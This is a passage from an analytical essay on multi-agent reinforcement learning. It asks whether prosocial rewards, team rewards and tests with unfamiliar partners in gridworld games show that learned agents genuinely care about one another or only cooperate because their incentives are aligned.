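In *From Centralized to Self-Supervised*, Xiang, Cross and colleagues (2023) later compared influence with a reward that has no social content. Agents receive this "curiosity" reward when they wrongly predict what they will see next. In Cleanup, groups of five curious agents did about as well as groups of five influence-seekers, and both did slightly better than agents on individual reward. The curious group divided into three agents that mostly cleaned and two that mostly ate. The best group with social value orientation divided the same way but was much better at both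 jobs. Groups that shared rewards, or shared one policy network, did better than both the curious and the influence-seeking groups.

This comparison is weaker evidence against the influence reward than it seems, because Xiang and colleagues trained for at most a million steps, while Jaques and colleagues took at least 20 million just to phase their reward in. With longer training, influence might have outperformed curiosity. The original results still show that an intrinsic reward can raise the cooperation score without containing anything about the welfare of others.

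### Sharing food when a partner is hungry

The influence reward avoids the access problem by leaving welfare out. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, kept welfare in and tried to get agents to infer it. Their agents practise *homeostasis*, which means keeping an internal state such as energy close to a set point. A *drive* $D$ measures how far the state has strayed, and the agent earns a reward when the drive falls:

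$$r_{t+1} = \beta\,(D_t - D_{t+1}).$$

The simplest task follows Frans de Waal's experiments on food sharing between capuchin monkeys separated by a mesh. One agent, the Possessor, has food. The other, the Partner, can only wait. Each agent's energy is either high or low, and high energy drops to low with probability 0.1 per step. At each step, the Possessor either eats, which sets its own energy to high, or passes food, which sets the Partner's energy to high. The episode ends after 2000 steps, or as soon as either agent's energy has been low for ten steps in a row.

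Yoshida and Man compared four conditions:

- *None*: the Possessor senses only its own energy and is rewarded only for regulating it.
- *Cognitive*: it also sees the Partner's energy, but its reward is unchanged.
- *Affective*: it does not see the Partner's energy, but its drive becomes $D = D_{\text{possessor}} + 0.5\,D_{\text{partner}}$.
- *Full*: it sees the Partner's energy and has the combined drive.

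Over 20 runs per condition, Possessors in the none and cognitive conditions rarely passed food, and their episodes stayed short. In the affective and full conditions, both agents stayed fed for long periods. Affective Possessors passed food often because they could not tell when the Partner needed it, while full Possessors passed it mainly when the Partner was low.

Two larger tasks gave the same result. In the first, the Possessor had to carry food along a row of five squares to a trapped Partner. In the second, both agents moved around an open field, and an accident could immobilize either one, which would then die in about 300 steps unless the other brought it food. Agents in the "none" and "cognitive" conditions again failed to share. With the combined drive, one agent would fetch food for an immobilized partner, which could then move again.

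These results follow closely from the reward. Since the reward is the fall in the drive, adding half the Partner's drive gives the Possessor

$$r = \beta\,\Delta_{\text{possessor}} + 0.5\,\beta\,\Delta_{\text{partner}},$$

where each $\Delta$ is the amount by which that agent's own drive fell. This is reward sharing with a weight of one half on the other agent. In these first experiments, the simulator also supplies the Partner's true energy, so the access problem remains.

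The Possessor also sacrifices very little by sharing. In the food-sharing task, the drive is about 0.05 at high energy and 3.00 at low energy, so feeding a hungry Partner immediately earns a Possessor with the combined drive about $1.47\beta$. If the Possessor's own energy is high, passing the food carries a 10% risk that its energy drops, but it can eat at the next step and recover nearly all of the loss. With the discount factor of 0.99, the expected loss is about $0.1 \times 2.94 \times 0.01\,\beta \approx 0.003\beta$. A weight far smaller than 0.5 would have made sharing worthwhile. With a weight of zero, even this small loss makes eating the better choice every time, as Yoshida and Man point out before they report any training.

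### What the Possessor loses if the Partner starves

The episode ends when either agent fails, so one might expect even a selfish Possessor to keep the Partner alive to prolong its own life. If so, the none and cognitive agents had a selfish reason to share, which would make their failure to do so more striking.

In fact, they had almost no such reason. Without discounting, the rewards over an episode sum to $\beta(D_{\text{start}} - D_{\text{end}})$. A well-fed Possessor that keeps eating has a constant drive and earns zero at every step. It also earns zero after the episode ends, so it loses no reward by dying early. Discounting doesn't change this, because a Possessor can earn a reward for recovering only after losing as much by getting hungry.

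The rule does affect the score, which is the length of the episode. A Possessor can regulate its own energy perfectly and still score badly because the Partner starved. In the row of five squares, an unfed Partner that starts at the set point lasts about 333 steps. When the researchers later repeated this task with inferred energy, episodes in the cognitive condition averaged between 295 and 368 steps, about as long as expected if the Partner got almost no food.

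So the experiments show only that an agent with nothing to gain from its partner's survival does not start helping just because it can see that the partner is hungry. They do not rule out that seeing another's need could be enough to produce help in other settings. If each step of survival had earned a point, a selfish Possessor would have gained by feeding the Partner, and seeing the Partner's energy would have helped it choose when to do so.

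### Inferring hunger from an expression

In their last experiment, Yoshida and Man stopped giving the Possessor the Partner's energy. Instead, each agent displays an "expression", a list of five numbers that a fixed random network computes from its internal state. Both agents have the same network, as members of one species might have similar faces. The Possessor then learns to read the Partner in three steps:

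1. It sees its own expressions and feels its own energy, so it can train a *self-decoder* to recover the energy from the expression.
2. It applies the self-decoder to the Partner's expression to estimate the Partner's energy.
3. In the affective and full conditions, it computes the Partner's drive from this estimate and adds half of it to its own.

The researchers also tested untrained self-decoders. The table gives the average episode length over 20 runs in the row of five squares, with 95% confidence intervals. In the cognitive and full conditions shown here, the Possessor also received the decoded energy as an input.

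| Condition | Trained self-decoder | Untrained self-decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | 342 ± 36 | 295 ± 26 |
| Affective | 2147 ± 558 | 1628 ± 795 |
| Full | 2812 ± 368 | 1182 ± 791 |

The self-decoder improves on the payoff-based designs because the Possessor never receives the Partner's energy and learns to estimate it only from experience of its own body. Accurate estimates helped in the full condition.

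Untrained decoders produce a meaningless number from the Partner's expression, yet the Partner lived more than five times as long in the affective condition as in the cognitive one. Yoshida and Man did not expect this, and suggest that it is related to energy being a continuous quantity in this task, since it did not happen in the food-sharing task. In some runs the random number may have been lower when the Partner was well fed, and the wide intervals are consistent with that guess. Some Partners would then have survived because feeding them reduced the number, even though it did not estimate their hunger.

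Much also remains hand-coded. The researchers chose the positive weight of 0.5, so the Partner's distress adds to the Possessor's own. A negative weight would have rewarded the Possessor for letting the Partner go hungry. They gave both agents identical expression networks and specified for the Possessor which five numbers belonged to the Partner. A person has to pick someone else's expression out of everything they see, and people do not all express hunger in the same way.

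Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019) took a related approach with Empathic DQN, an extension of a standard Q-learning method. The agent sums its own expected reward and an estimate of how well other agents are doing. It has no access to the others' rewards, so the method assumes that some experiences, such as physical harm, are bad for everyone. Here too, the researchers decided in advance that the others' welfare would count.

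The "emergence of prosocial behavior" that Yoshida and Man describe is therefore the emergence of food-sharing from a drive that already included the Partner's hunger. They acknowledged much the same in an earlier version, *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024), which concluded that agents need some motivation beyond their own homeostasis. This is compatible with the compact generator hypothesis, which allows for innate social drives. But the experiments start from a social drive and show what behaviour it produces, so they cannot show where concern for others comes from.

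### Does empathy arise by default?

Agents may come to care about others without a designer writing that concern into their reward. Millidge (2023), in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, argues that basic empathy is a side effect of how mammalian brains learn. The brain cannot experience the reward of every possible situation, so it learns a *reward model* that predicts reward from its internal description of a situation. Describing "I am in pain" and "she is in pain" with separate concepts would be wasteful, so the two descriptions overlap. A reward model trained on one's own pain should then also predict something bad when another person is in pain. Evolution can strengthen or suppress this response, but the response did not have to evolve separately. Millidge notes that the theory predicts more empathy for those who resemble us, and that people empathise less with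 species more distantly related to them.

Byrnes answers in *Against empathy-by-default* (2024) that the spillover would not last. A child who likes tofu may expect to like feta because they look similar, but learns from the first bite whether that is true. Similarly, a baby who enjoys hugs might briefly enjoy seeing someone else get one. But the baby gets no hug, so the reward model corrects the mistaken prediction.

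A small example shows both effects. Suppose a reward model adds up one weight for each feature of a situation, and all weights start at zero. The features are "eating", "me" and "someone else".

| Training so far | "Eating" | "Me" | "Someone else" | Prediction: I eat | Prediction: someone else eats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| My own meals, reward 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Also others' meals, reward 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | −1/3 | 1 | 0 |

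After the first stage of training by small corrections, half the reward spills over to other people's meals, as Millidge expects. The second stage removes this spillover, as Byrnes expects. The model still uses the feature "eating" for both one's own meals and other people's. Byrnes agrees that this overlap in meaning is permanent, but denies that it motivates anyone by itself.

Byrnes had raised the objection earlier, in the comments on Millidge's essay, using chocolate as the example. Millidge replied that people do become desensitised, and that where they don't, the brain may have a mechanism that supplies a real reward when the empathic signal fires, positive for a friend and negative for an enemy. The prediction would then be correct, and learning would preserve it. This answers the objection, but only by adding an innate social mechanism much like the one in Byrnes's *Neuroscience of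 human social instincts*. The "default" then provides only the raw material for such a mechanism. Byrnes seems to have the stronger case on lasting motivation, at least for a learner that gets regular feedback.

In the comments on Byrnes's essay, Matthew Barnett proposed another way that concern for others could arise without a social drive. He argued that in a well-run society, hurting others rarely benefits the person who does it, and that people come to treat this practical lesson as a moral principle, which they keep when circumstances change. If so, aligned incentives could themselves produce values. Byrnes objected that wearing comfortable shoes and using a bookmark are also usually good ideas, yet nobody thinks it wicked to do otherwise, and people drop such habits as soon as they stop being useful. He thinks an innate drive to be liked and admired explains why people moralise certain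 rules. Barnett agreed that only some useful habits become moral ones, and suggested that these are the ones people are taught to see in moral terms, especially where trust is at stake.

In Yoshida and Man's cognitive condition, the Possessor's network received both its own energy level and the Partner's, but the Possessor showed no concern for the Partner. This result fits Byrnes's view but is only weak evidence against Millidge's claim. The two energy levels were separate inputs with separate weights, so nothing pushed the network to represent both agents' hunger in the same way. Millidge's argument also depends on the network having a general model of its world, and this network had only 16 hidden units in the food-sharing task and no separate training to build such a model. Any early spillover could also have disappeared by the end of training, as Byrnes would predict.

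The affective condition with the self-decoder is more informative about what a lasting mechanism might need. The self-decoder learns only from the Possessor's own body, so no feedback ever teaches it that the Partner's hunger is not the Possessor's. Its estimate feeds into the reward, so the Partner's hunger lowers the Possessor's reward, and further training reinforces feeding the Partner instead of correcting it. Byrnes's circuit works the same way: a predictor learns from one's own feelings, and the brain applies it to someone else without updating it. Yoshida and Man have shown that this can work in a small simulation, once somebody has built the connection between the estimate and the reward and chosen its sign.

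## Whether shared reward is a fair comparison

Prosocial rewards raised cooperation in Cleanup, Harvest and the food-sharing tasks. A plain team reward also raised it in most of the games where researchers tried one. A sceptic can turn this into an argument:

1. Researchers compute a cooperation metric only from what the agents do and earn together.
2. Agents on a shared team reward can score highly on such a metric.
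3. Agents on a shared team reward need not care about one another.
4. So a high score does not show that agents care about one another.
5. Still less does it show that learning generated their values.

Premise 1 is true by construction, because collective return, equality, sustainability and public contribution are all calculated from the record of an episode, so two groups with the same record get the same scores. Premise 2 is an empirical claim, and the SocialJax results support it in several games, even though agents sometimes train badly on team rewards. Premise 3 is only that such agents might not care, and an agent that has only a habit of cleaning is enough to establish that. Step 4 follows if "show" means "prove".

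Step 5 also requires that learning generate the agent's concern for its partner. If an agent rewarded for its partner's apples came to want its partner to have apples, it might care, but the reward function would already have specified that concern, so learning would not have generated it.

In *Games Social Animals Play* (1999), the philosopher Philip Kitcher raised a similar doubt about an older kind of simulation, in which Brian Skyrms used a bargaining game to study the evolution of fairness. Two players each demand a share of some good, and if the demands add up to more than the whole, a referee takes everything. Most simulated populations evolved until everyone asked for half, and Skyrms saw in this "a beginning of an explanation of the origin of our concept of justice".

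Kitcher thought that the simulations explained, at best, why we might behave fairly. People with a concept of justice also resent someone who grabs more than a fair share, and they distinguish this from other ways people get in their way. In the simulations, a greedy mutant dies out without anybody resenting it. Kitcher was more worried about the simulations' setting. When two of our ancestors found a fruit tree, one was usually stronger and could take the fruit, and a referee with the power to enforce the rules could have taken it from both. The gridworlds are convenient in a different way, because their simulator reports everyone's payoffs accurately.

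### The case against a shared-reward baseline

In the supplement to their 2018 paper on inequity aversion, Hughes and colleagues wrote that maximising joint utility is "not a relevant baseline for our research". They gave four reasons, and how strong these reasons are depends on whether the research is about how cooperation emerges or about values.

Their main reason is that a team reward "assumes away the problem of emergent altruism on the individual level". They want to know which biases in individuals lead human groups to cooperate. A team reward can't be the answer, because no person receives everybody's income. It also can't represent a group in which only some members have the bias. Some of their most interesting results come from such groups, including one in which a single envious agent kept an orchard going.

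Three small games in the same supplement support their argument. Two agents are in separate rooms, and one of them has a button. The last column below is a prediction from the definition of a team reward, not a result from the paper.

| Game | Effect of the button | Behaviour in the experiment | Prediction for a team reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictate apples | Sends all the presser's uneaten apples to the other agent | Guilty agents press | Indifferent, since the total stays the same |
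| Give apples | Gives the other agent extra apples at no cost to the presser | Guilty agents press | Press |
| Take apples | Destroys the other agent's uneaten apples | Envious agents press | Never press |

Agents given individual reward did not press in any of the three games. In laboratory versions of the first game, most people give away between 10% and 50% of what they have. Inequity aversion predicts that some people will give, while a team reward makes no specific prediction. Inequity aversion is therefore the better model of human giving, and Hughes and colleagues are right not to treat the team reward as a serious competitor.

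But when the claim is about values, the team reward serves as a baseline that shows how much cooperation to expect from aligned incentives alone. A drug trial includes a placebo for a similar reason. Patients who take the placebo often get better too, so recovery alone doesn't show that the drug worked. This comparison is useful even if team rewards don't describe what motivates people.

The objection that shared reward builds in altruism also applies to inequity aversion. Hughes and colleagues chose the strengths of guilt and envy by searching over values, so the agents' rewards depended on others' payoffs before training began. Training produced cooperation in agents that were already averse to inequity. They acknowledge this, writing that it "remains to be seen" whether evolving agents could acquire inequity aversion.

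They also object that agents learn poorly from team rewards, and more poorly as groups grow. This is a reasonable objection to using a team reward to explain how people cooperate, since people often do so in large groups. It matters less for a claim about values, because the sceptic needs only some way of aligning incentives that scores highly. If equal sharing fails in a particular game, giving partial weight to others' payoffs may succeed, as it did in Clean Up for Guo and colleagues.

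The third reason is that agents in realistic settings may not have access to the collective reward, for instance because of privacy. Hughes and colleagues are poorly placed to make this objection, because they let every agent observe every other agent's smoothed payoffs. A team reward requires only the total, while the inequity formula generally requires each agent's payoff separately, so their method uses more private information than the baseline they reject. Jaques and colleagues are better placed to object, because they criticise earlier work for letting agents view one another's rewards, and their influence reward does not require it.

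The assumption that agents know one another's rewards is less realistic in some cases than in others. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), which estimates agents' altruism from their behaviour, also makes this assumption and defends it as reasonable when familiar individuals interact. That seems fair for old friends, who know roughly what the other enjoys, but less so for five strangers at a river.

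Finally, Hughes and colleagues say that agents trained on a group reward are "by definition overfitting to the outcomes of their co-players". But overfitting means doing well with familiar partners and badly with new ones, so it has to be shown by testing agents with new partners, not by definition. Guilty agents are also trained on a reward that depends on their co-players' outcomes, and the researchers themselves call them "quite exploitable" unless they make up most of the group. Still, overfitting matters for both kinds of research. An agent that helps only the partners it trained with would be a poor model of human cooperation and weak evidence of concern for others in general.

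### Too many rewards produce the same score

Even if the only aim is to find the biases behind human cooperation, a high score can't by itself show which biases people have, because many different ones can produce cooperation. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists many intrinsic rewards that had already done so in Clean Up, including inequity aversion, social value orientation, a taste for influence and a drive to be as nice as one's partners.

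The 2025 study therefore added human players. Groups of five people succeeded in Clean Up when they could identify each other and track reputations, and failed when anonymous. The researchers then gave artificial agents an intrinsic reward for reputation, which mainly penalised an agent for contributing less than its peers. These agents also cooperated when identifiable and failed when anonymous. Both people and agents took turns cleaning, although the game allowed other ways of dividing the work.

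This comparison is more informative than a high score. The researchers point out that the earlier intrinsic rewards probably wouldn't reproduce the effect of anonymity, because they don't depend on identifying individuals. The same should be true of a team reward, which is given for a clean river no matter who cleans it. The drive that best matched human behaviour was concern for one's own standing rather than for others' welfare. The researchers caution, though, that other models might fit equally well and that reputation may not be what underlies human cooperation in the game.

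### Cooperation as weak evidence of caring

If caring agents are at all more likely to reach a high score than agents that don't care, a high score is evidence, though not proof, that an agent cares. The strength of that evidence depends on how much more likely they are to reach it.

Take some invented numbers. Before seeing any results, an observer thinks it 50% likely that a group of agents with aligned incentives also care about one another. Caring agents would reach a high score 90% of the time, and agents that merely have aligned incentives would reach it 85% of the time. By Bayes' rule, after a high score,

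$$P(\text{caring} \mid \text{high score}) = \frac{0.90 \times 0.50}{0.90 \times 0.50 + 0.85 \times 0.50} \approx 0.51 .$$

The observer's belief moves from 50% to about 51%, and reaching 90% would take 39 independent results of this kind. Results from 39 gridworlds would not be independent, because whatever let uncaring agents succeed in the first few games will probably let them succeed in the rest.

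The result looks more impressive if the observer also considers a third possibility, that the agents neither care nor have aligned incentives. Suppose the observer gives each of the three an equal chance, and agents of the third kind reach a high score only 5% of the time. A high score then raises the probability of caring from 33% to 50%, but almost all of that increase comes from ruling out the third possibility. Researchers who added others' payoffs to an agent's reward could have ruled it out before training, because they already knew the agent's incentives were not purely selfish. If an experiment compares a prosocial reward only with individual reward, readers who take the improvement as evidence of caring make the same mistake.

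Caring could even make a high score less likely. In SocialJax, agents with the most altruistic setting sometimes left apples uneaten and scored lower than agents on common reward. If 80% of caring agents reached a high score, against 85% of the others, a high score would lower the observer's belief that an agent cares from 50% to about 48%. Nobody has measured these likelihoods, so it isn't clear whether a high score is evidence for or against caring. If 90% of caring agents but only 10% of the others behaved in a certain way, seeing that behavior would raise the belief from 50% to 90%.

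### Kin selection and aligned incentives

So far, the argument treats aligned incentives as an alternative to caring. Evolution suggests that they may also be a cause of it.

According to *Hamilton's rule*, natural selection favours helping a relative when

$$rb > c ,$$

where $c$ is the cost to the helper, $b$ is the benefit to the relative (both in expected offspring) and $r$ is their relatedness. The value of $r$ is 1/2 for full siblings and for parent and child, and 1/8 for full cousins. Giving up one offspring so that a sibling can have three more therefore pays in terms of genes ($1.5 > 1$), while doing the same for a cousin does not ($0.375 < 1$). This process is called *kin selection*.

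*Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* tested its relatedness-weighted reward on 64 agents, one for each combination of six genes with two variants each. This reward becomes a team reward when all agents have the same genes. Every agent played a Prisoner's Dilemma with every other and learned separately how to treat each opponent. Agents came to cooperate with those who shared more than a fraction $c/b$ of their genes, as Hamilton's rule predicts. Without the relatedness term, they all defected. Each agent was only a table of expected rewards with a row for each opponent, and it considered only the current round. Such a table can record that cooperating with opponent 17 brings a higher reward, but it cannot represent how well opponent 17 is doing. So agents can follow Hamilton's rule without caring about each other, which supports premise 3.

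Parents are different, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* explains why with an argument from Elliott Sober. If good care is an evolutionary advantage, parents who really care about their children will tend to spread more of their genes than parents who only pretend to care. The parent's concern is no less real because the child's interests align with those of the parent's genes.

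Altruism in the biological sense can evolve only under some alignment of this kind. The encyclopedia illustrates this with animals that meet in pairs. Two altruists have 11 offspring each, two selfish animals have 5 each, and in a mixed pair the selfish animal has 20 and the altruist none. If the types are equally common and pair at random, altruists average 5.5 offspring and selfish animals 12.5. Altruists do better only if animals meet their own type more than about 77% of the time. Sober and David Sloan Wilson pointed out that calling the resulting behaviour "really selfish" reserves the word "altruistic" for behaviour that could never evolve.

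So the sceptic should concede that a shared reward might also produce caring. But kin selection doesn't make the gridworld results better evidence of caring, for two reasons.

*Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) distinguishes evolution, which acts on replicators such as genes, from reinforcement learning, which acts on the agents that carry them. Parents have drives that evolution favored because they tended to increase the number of gene copies passed on, but a parent's brain doesn't receive that number as a reward. An experiment that writes relatedness directly into an agent's reward leaves out how such drives evolved, which is a large part of what an evolutionary explanation of kindness has to explain.

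Sober's argument also works only where caring does better than its substitutes. Children get ill, lost and frightened in ways that no fixed rule covers, so a parent who wants the child to be well has an advantage over one who has only a few good habits. Agents in Cleanup need only a clean river from one another, and a habit of cleaning provides that as well as real concern would.

### What the papers claim

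Much of this argument would be unfair as a criticism of the papers, since most of them claim only that their agents cooperate, not that they care about each other. Hughes and colleagues (2018) conclude that their results "help explain how large-scale cooperation may emerge and persist". Jaques and colleagues claim better coordination and communication, and infer from higher collective reward only that agents "learned to cooperate more effectively". Wang and colleagues use "altruistic behavior" in their title, but say only that their method points to "a potential mechanism" for the evolution of social biases.

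The word "altruism" makes it easy to read too much into such results. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) uses "Altruism" for a reward that mixes an agent's own payoff with the group's average. When all the weight is on the average, this is a shared team reward. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* represents altruism as a weight on others' welfare, where 0 means indifference and 1 means valuing others as much as oneself. By that definition, every agent on a team reward is fully altruistic, whatever it has learned, and premise 3 is false if "caring" is defined the same way. Researchers can define a technical term as they like, but a reader who gives "altruism" its everyday meaning will think the experiment revealed something about the agents' motives, when the agents were altruistic by definition.

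Hughes and colleagues (2025) use stronger language, describing intrinsic motivations as a way to make "selfish and solipsistic agents care about one another". In the same passage, they say these rewards are mathematically equivalent to shaping, the ordinary practice of adding rewards to steer learning, except that they are interpreted as mechanisms inside the agent. So "care" is an interpretation of the reward term, and the paper doesn't test it separately.

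Yoshida and Man suggest more broadly that prosocial behaviour requires, at a minimum, "an internalized motivation for the well-being of others". But agents can cooperate without any such motivation where helping brings other benefits, as Chiva Gil's reputation-tracking agents did. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) goes further and presents built-in incentives as essential for aligning agents with human altruistic values. Its agents draw on their own experience to imagine how their actions would affect others, and they have a built-in motivation to avoid harm. That could well make them safer, but the claim is about designing machines and is little evidence of how people acquire their values.

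So it is mostly readers who draw conclusions about human values from gridworlds. The aintelope volunteers came close to doing so, but they expressed the connection only as a hope, and Byrnes doesn't rely on gridworlds.

### The argument after the objections

Shared reward is a poor model of human cooperation but a fair control for claims about motives. With that distinction in place, the argument needs some changes:

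1. Premise 1 stands for scores from a single setting. A comparison between settings, such as identifiable and anonymous play, can reveal more about why agents cooperate, though it too relies on behaviour.
2. Premise 2 has to be checked in each game, and the best comparison may be a partial weight on others' payoffs instead of an equal share.
3. Premise 3 stands if caring is a matter of what an agent wants and not of how its reward is defined. It does not mean that agents with aligned incentives don't care.
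4. Step 4 becomes a claim about degree. A high score supports caring only to the extent that caring agents are more likely to reach it than uncaring agents with the same incentives, and in these games the difference may be tiny or even negative.
5. Step 5 survives all the objections. Even proof that an agent cared about its partner's apples would not be evidence of value generation if its reward had included those apples from the start.

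## What agents, people and animals do when the incentive is removed

Someone who helps only for a reward should stop helping when the reward stops. Economists, psychologists and biologists have used this idea for decades to test people and animals, and a few experiments with artificial agents come close to such a test. These tests are hard to design because a helper may keep helping out of habit or for some gain the experimenter overlooked.

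### Removing the gain or the beneficiary

Suppose helping costs the helper $c$ and gives the recipient a benefit $b$. The helper gets a known gain $g$ from helping, such as a share of a team reward, and perhaps a hidden gain $h$ that the experimenter has not noticed. If the helper gives the recipient's benefit a weight $w$, it does best by helping when

$$g + h + wb > c .$$

An experimenter can remove $g$ and see whether the help continues. With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3, continued help would mean that $h + 3w$ is above 1, so either $w$ is above $1/3$ or the hidden gain $h$ is large enough to bring the total above 1. The experimenter can also remove $b$ by pairing the helper with something that cannot benefit, such as a computer. If the help continues at the same level, it was probably not for the recipient's sake, unless the helper is confused about who benefits.

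A helper can keep helping out of habit after either change. Both tests also depend on the helper knowing what has changed. A salesperson who hasn't heard that her firm has abolished team commission will keep helping her colleagues because she still expects to be paid for it.

### Team-reward agents among strangers

Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, built over 80 scenarios that test trained agents with unfamiliar bots. Each scenario combines one of 21 games with a *background population* of these bots. The agents under test, the *focal population*, can train together on the game for as long as the researchers like, but they never encounter the bots in training and do not learn during the test. The researchers made many of the bots by rewarding unusual behaviour or by scripting sequences of simple behaviours.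 For example, one bot in the game Clean Up cleans only while others are cleaning.

In some scenarios the focal agents outnumber the bots, and in others a few focal agents join a larger group of bots. A "universalization" test fills every place with copies of one focal agent, to see what would happen if everyone behaved as that agent does.

Leibo and colleagues trained three learning algorithms both with individual reward and with a reward shared among all players. They call the agents trained with shared reward "prosocial". The table gives some results for V-MPO, the algorithm that did best on average. Each figure is the average payoff of a focal agent, excluding the bots' payoffs.

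| Game and company | Individual reward | Shared reward |
|---|---|---|
| Clean Up: the group it trained with | 0 | 189 |
| Clean Up: four agents with three free-riding bots | 0 | 28 |
| Clean Up: copies of one agent | 1 | 14 |
| Harvest (open): the group it trained with | 16 | 66 |
| Harvest (open): fourteen agents with two greedy bots | 16 | 25 |
| Harvest (open): ten agents with six greedy bots | 16 | 13 |
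| Prisoner's Dilemma: the group it trained with | 7 | 19 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: six agents with two defecting bots | 7 | 6 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: one agent with seven cooperating bots | 21 | 6 |
| Stag Hunt: the group it trained with | 27 | 25 |
| Stag Hunt: one agent with seven bots that hunt hares | 21 | 4 |

In the first three games, agents trained on shared reward did much better than selfish agents in their own groups, but lost most or all of this advantage among strangers. In Harvest, their average score fell from 66 to 25 when two of the sixteen players were greedy bots. Across the whole suite, the shared-reward agents scored lower than the selfish ones. Leibo and colleagues attribute this partly to the difficulty of learning from a shared reward and partly to what the agents had practised. In games such as Stag Hunt, they had learned only how to cooperate with other cooperators,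 so defectors could exploit them.

We might also expect a low score from a kind agent. A visitor to seven unconditional cooperators earns the most by defecting against all of them, as the selfish agents seem to have done. However, the team-reward agents earned only 6 there, compared with 19 among themselves, so reluctance to exploit cooperators does not fully explain their low score.

The bots' own payoffs are better evidence of who benefited. Leibo and colleagues measured these in scenarios where focal agents did not outnumber the bots, excluding purely competitive games. On average, the bots earned more with prosocial agents than with selfish ones. The main exceptions were the chemistry and cooking games, where the prosocial agents had not learned to do their part. In Chicken, where two aggressive players hurt each other, the bots earned far more with prosocial agents but shared the gains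 a little less equally.

These results may suggest that the agents had learned something like a general concern for others. They had trained with one group, yet strangers benefited from their presence, often while the agents lost out. Strangers would not have benefited if the agents had only learned to help particular teammates.

The agents had no way of knowing that the strangers did not share their reward. In training, every player present had shared the reward, so training reinforced whatever benefited the players present. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, players' colours were reshuffled between episodes, so an agent could not recognise a former teammate by colour. An agent that pursued reward, one that cared about the other players and one that cooperated out of habit could all have treated the strangers as they had treated their teammates. Leibo and colleagues call the bots' higher payoffs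 "unsurprising", because they had trained the prosocial agents to maximise the other players' rewards.

Two of the results fit habit better than concern for others. In Stag Hunt, an agent among seven hare hunters does best by hunting hares too. If it keeps looking for a partner to hunt stag with, it does badly and, in the ordinary version of the game, doesn't help the hare hunters either. In Clean Up, the average payoff fell from 189 to 14 when copies of one agent filled all the places, which suggests that each agent had learned a fixed role. An agent that wanted the others to eat would presumably go and clean the river when it saw that no apples were growing. But this isn't conclusive, because an agent that had always left the cleaning to others might not have learned how to do it.

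*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the suite to over 50 games and 250 scenarios. Prosocial agents again scored lower overall, but they did best in Clean Up, the Prisoner's Dilemma, Stag Hunt and two versions of Harvest, so their earlier failure in Stag Hunt was not an inevitable result of shared reward. A high score among strangers can also reflect the strangers' work. In one cooking scenario, agents that acted at random scored higher than every trained agent because they stayed out of the skilled bots' way.

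The results of a later contest support the same conclusion. In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) analysed entries from 23 teams that the organisers had tested on 51 new Melting Pot scenarios. They labelled each scenario with the prosocial abilities it required and estimated how much of each ability an entry had. The top entries tended to earn high scores in scenarios that required none of these abilities, and some lower-scoring entries had stronger cooperative abilities. The winner used a hard-coded policy for particular games.

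*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar contest, held in 2024, for agents built on language models. The entries had moderate success at negotiating with unfamiliar partners but struggled when they had to persuade others or enforce norms. The organisers chose scenarios in which an agent could reach its own goal only by finding gains for everyone. This is a sensible way to measure cooperative skill, but it keeps the incentives aligned, so the scores are weak evidence about the agents' motives.

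A designer could use a Melting Pot scenario to study motives by visibly marking some players and excluding those players' payoffs from the shared reward during training. Agents could then learn from the mark when helping would not increase their reward.

### Buttons that give apples away

The three button games in Hughes and colleagues (2018) look closer to a test of cooperation without an incentive, because agents penalised for getting more reward than others gave apples to a neighbour without gaining any themselves. In the game with extra apples, the agent with the button also started with twice as many apples as its neighbour.

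The result depends on whether the guilty agents still received their intrinsic reward. The paper does not state how the researchers trained agents for these games. But it does not mention transferring agents from Cleanup or Harvest, and it notes that guilty agents gave their apples away when this "could only reduce their own (extrinsic) payoff". The word "extrinsic" suggests that the agents still received an intrinsic reward and that pressing increased it.

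The earlier estimate of guilt penalties supports the same conclusion. An agent that is ahead loses more to guilt than it gains by eating an apple. If it has only one neighbour and stays ahead, it gains about 1.4 when the neighbour eats the apple instead, so giving apples away raises its total reward. In terms of the inequality above, Hughes and colleagues removed the gain in apples but probably left the gain in reward.

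A stricter version would first let agents learn what the buttons do, then freeze their policies and change the situation so that pressing no longer reduces guilt. The agents would need some way to detect the change, because deleting the guilt term from the code would not affect a frozen policy.

### Unfamiliar partners in Overcooked and Hanabi

Some agents help the partners they trained with but fail with new ones because they don't know how to help them. Researchers have studied this in *Overcooked*, a cooking game in which two players earn the same score for every dish they serve, so neither gains by failing to help the other.

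Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, trained agents by *self-play*, in which an agent practises with copies of itself. The agents did very well with those copies, but with a model of a human player they did significantly worse than agents trained to play with that model. The same pattern appeared with real players, though less strongly. Gessler, Dizdarević and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, describe such failures in a simple kitchen where either player can do every job. When a person left plates on several counters, trained agents stood in corners or kept picking up and putting down the same onion.

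We can infer little about the agents' motives from this failure. The shared score still rewarded them for helping, and they had the skills for every step. A person who cares about a lost tourist may also fail to help because they share no language.

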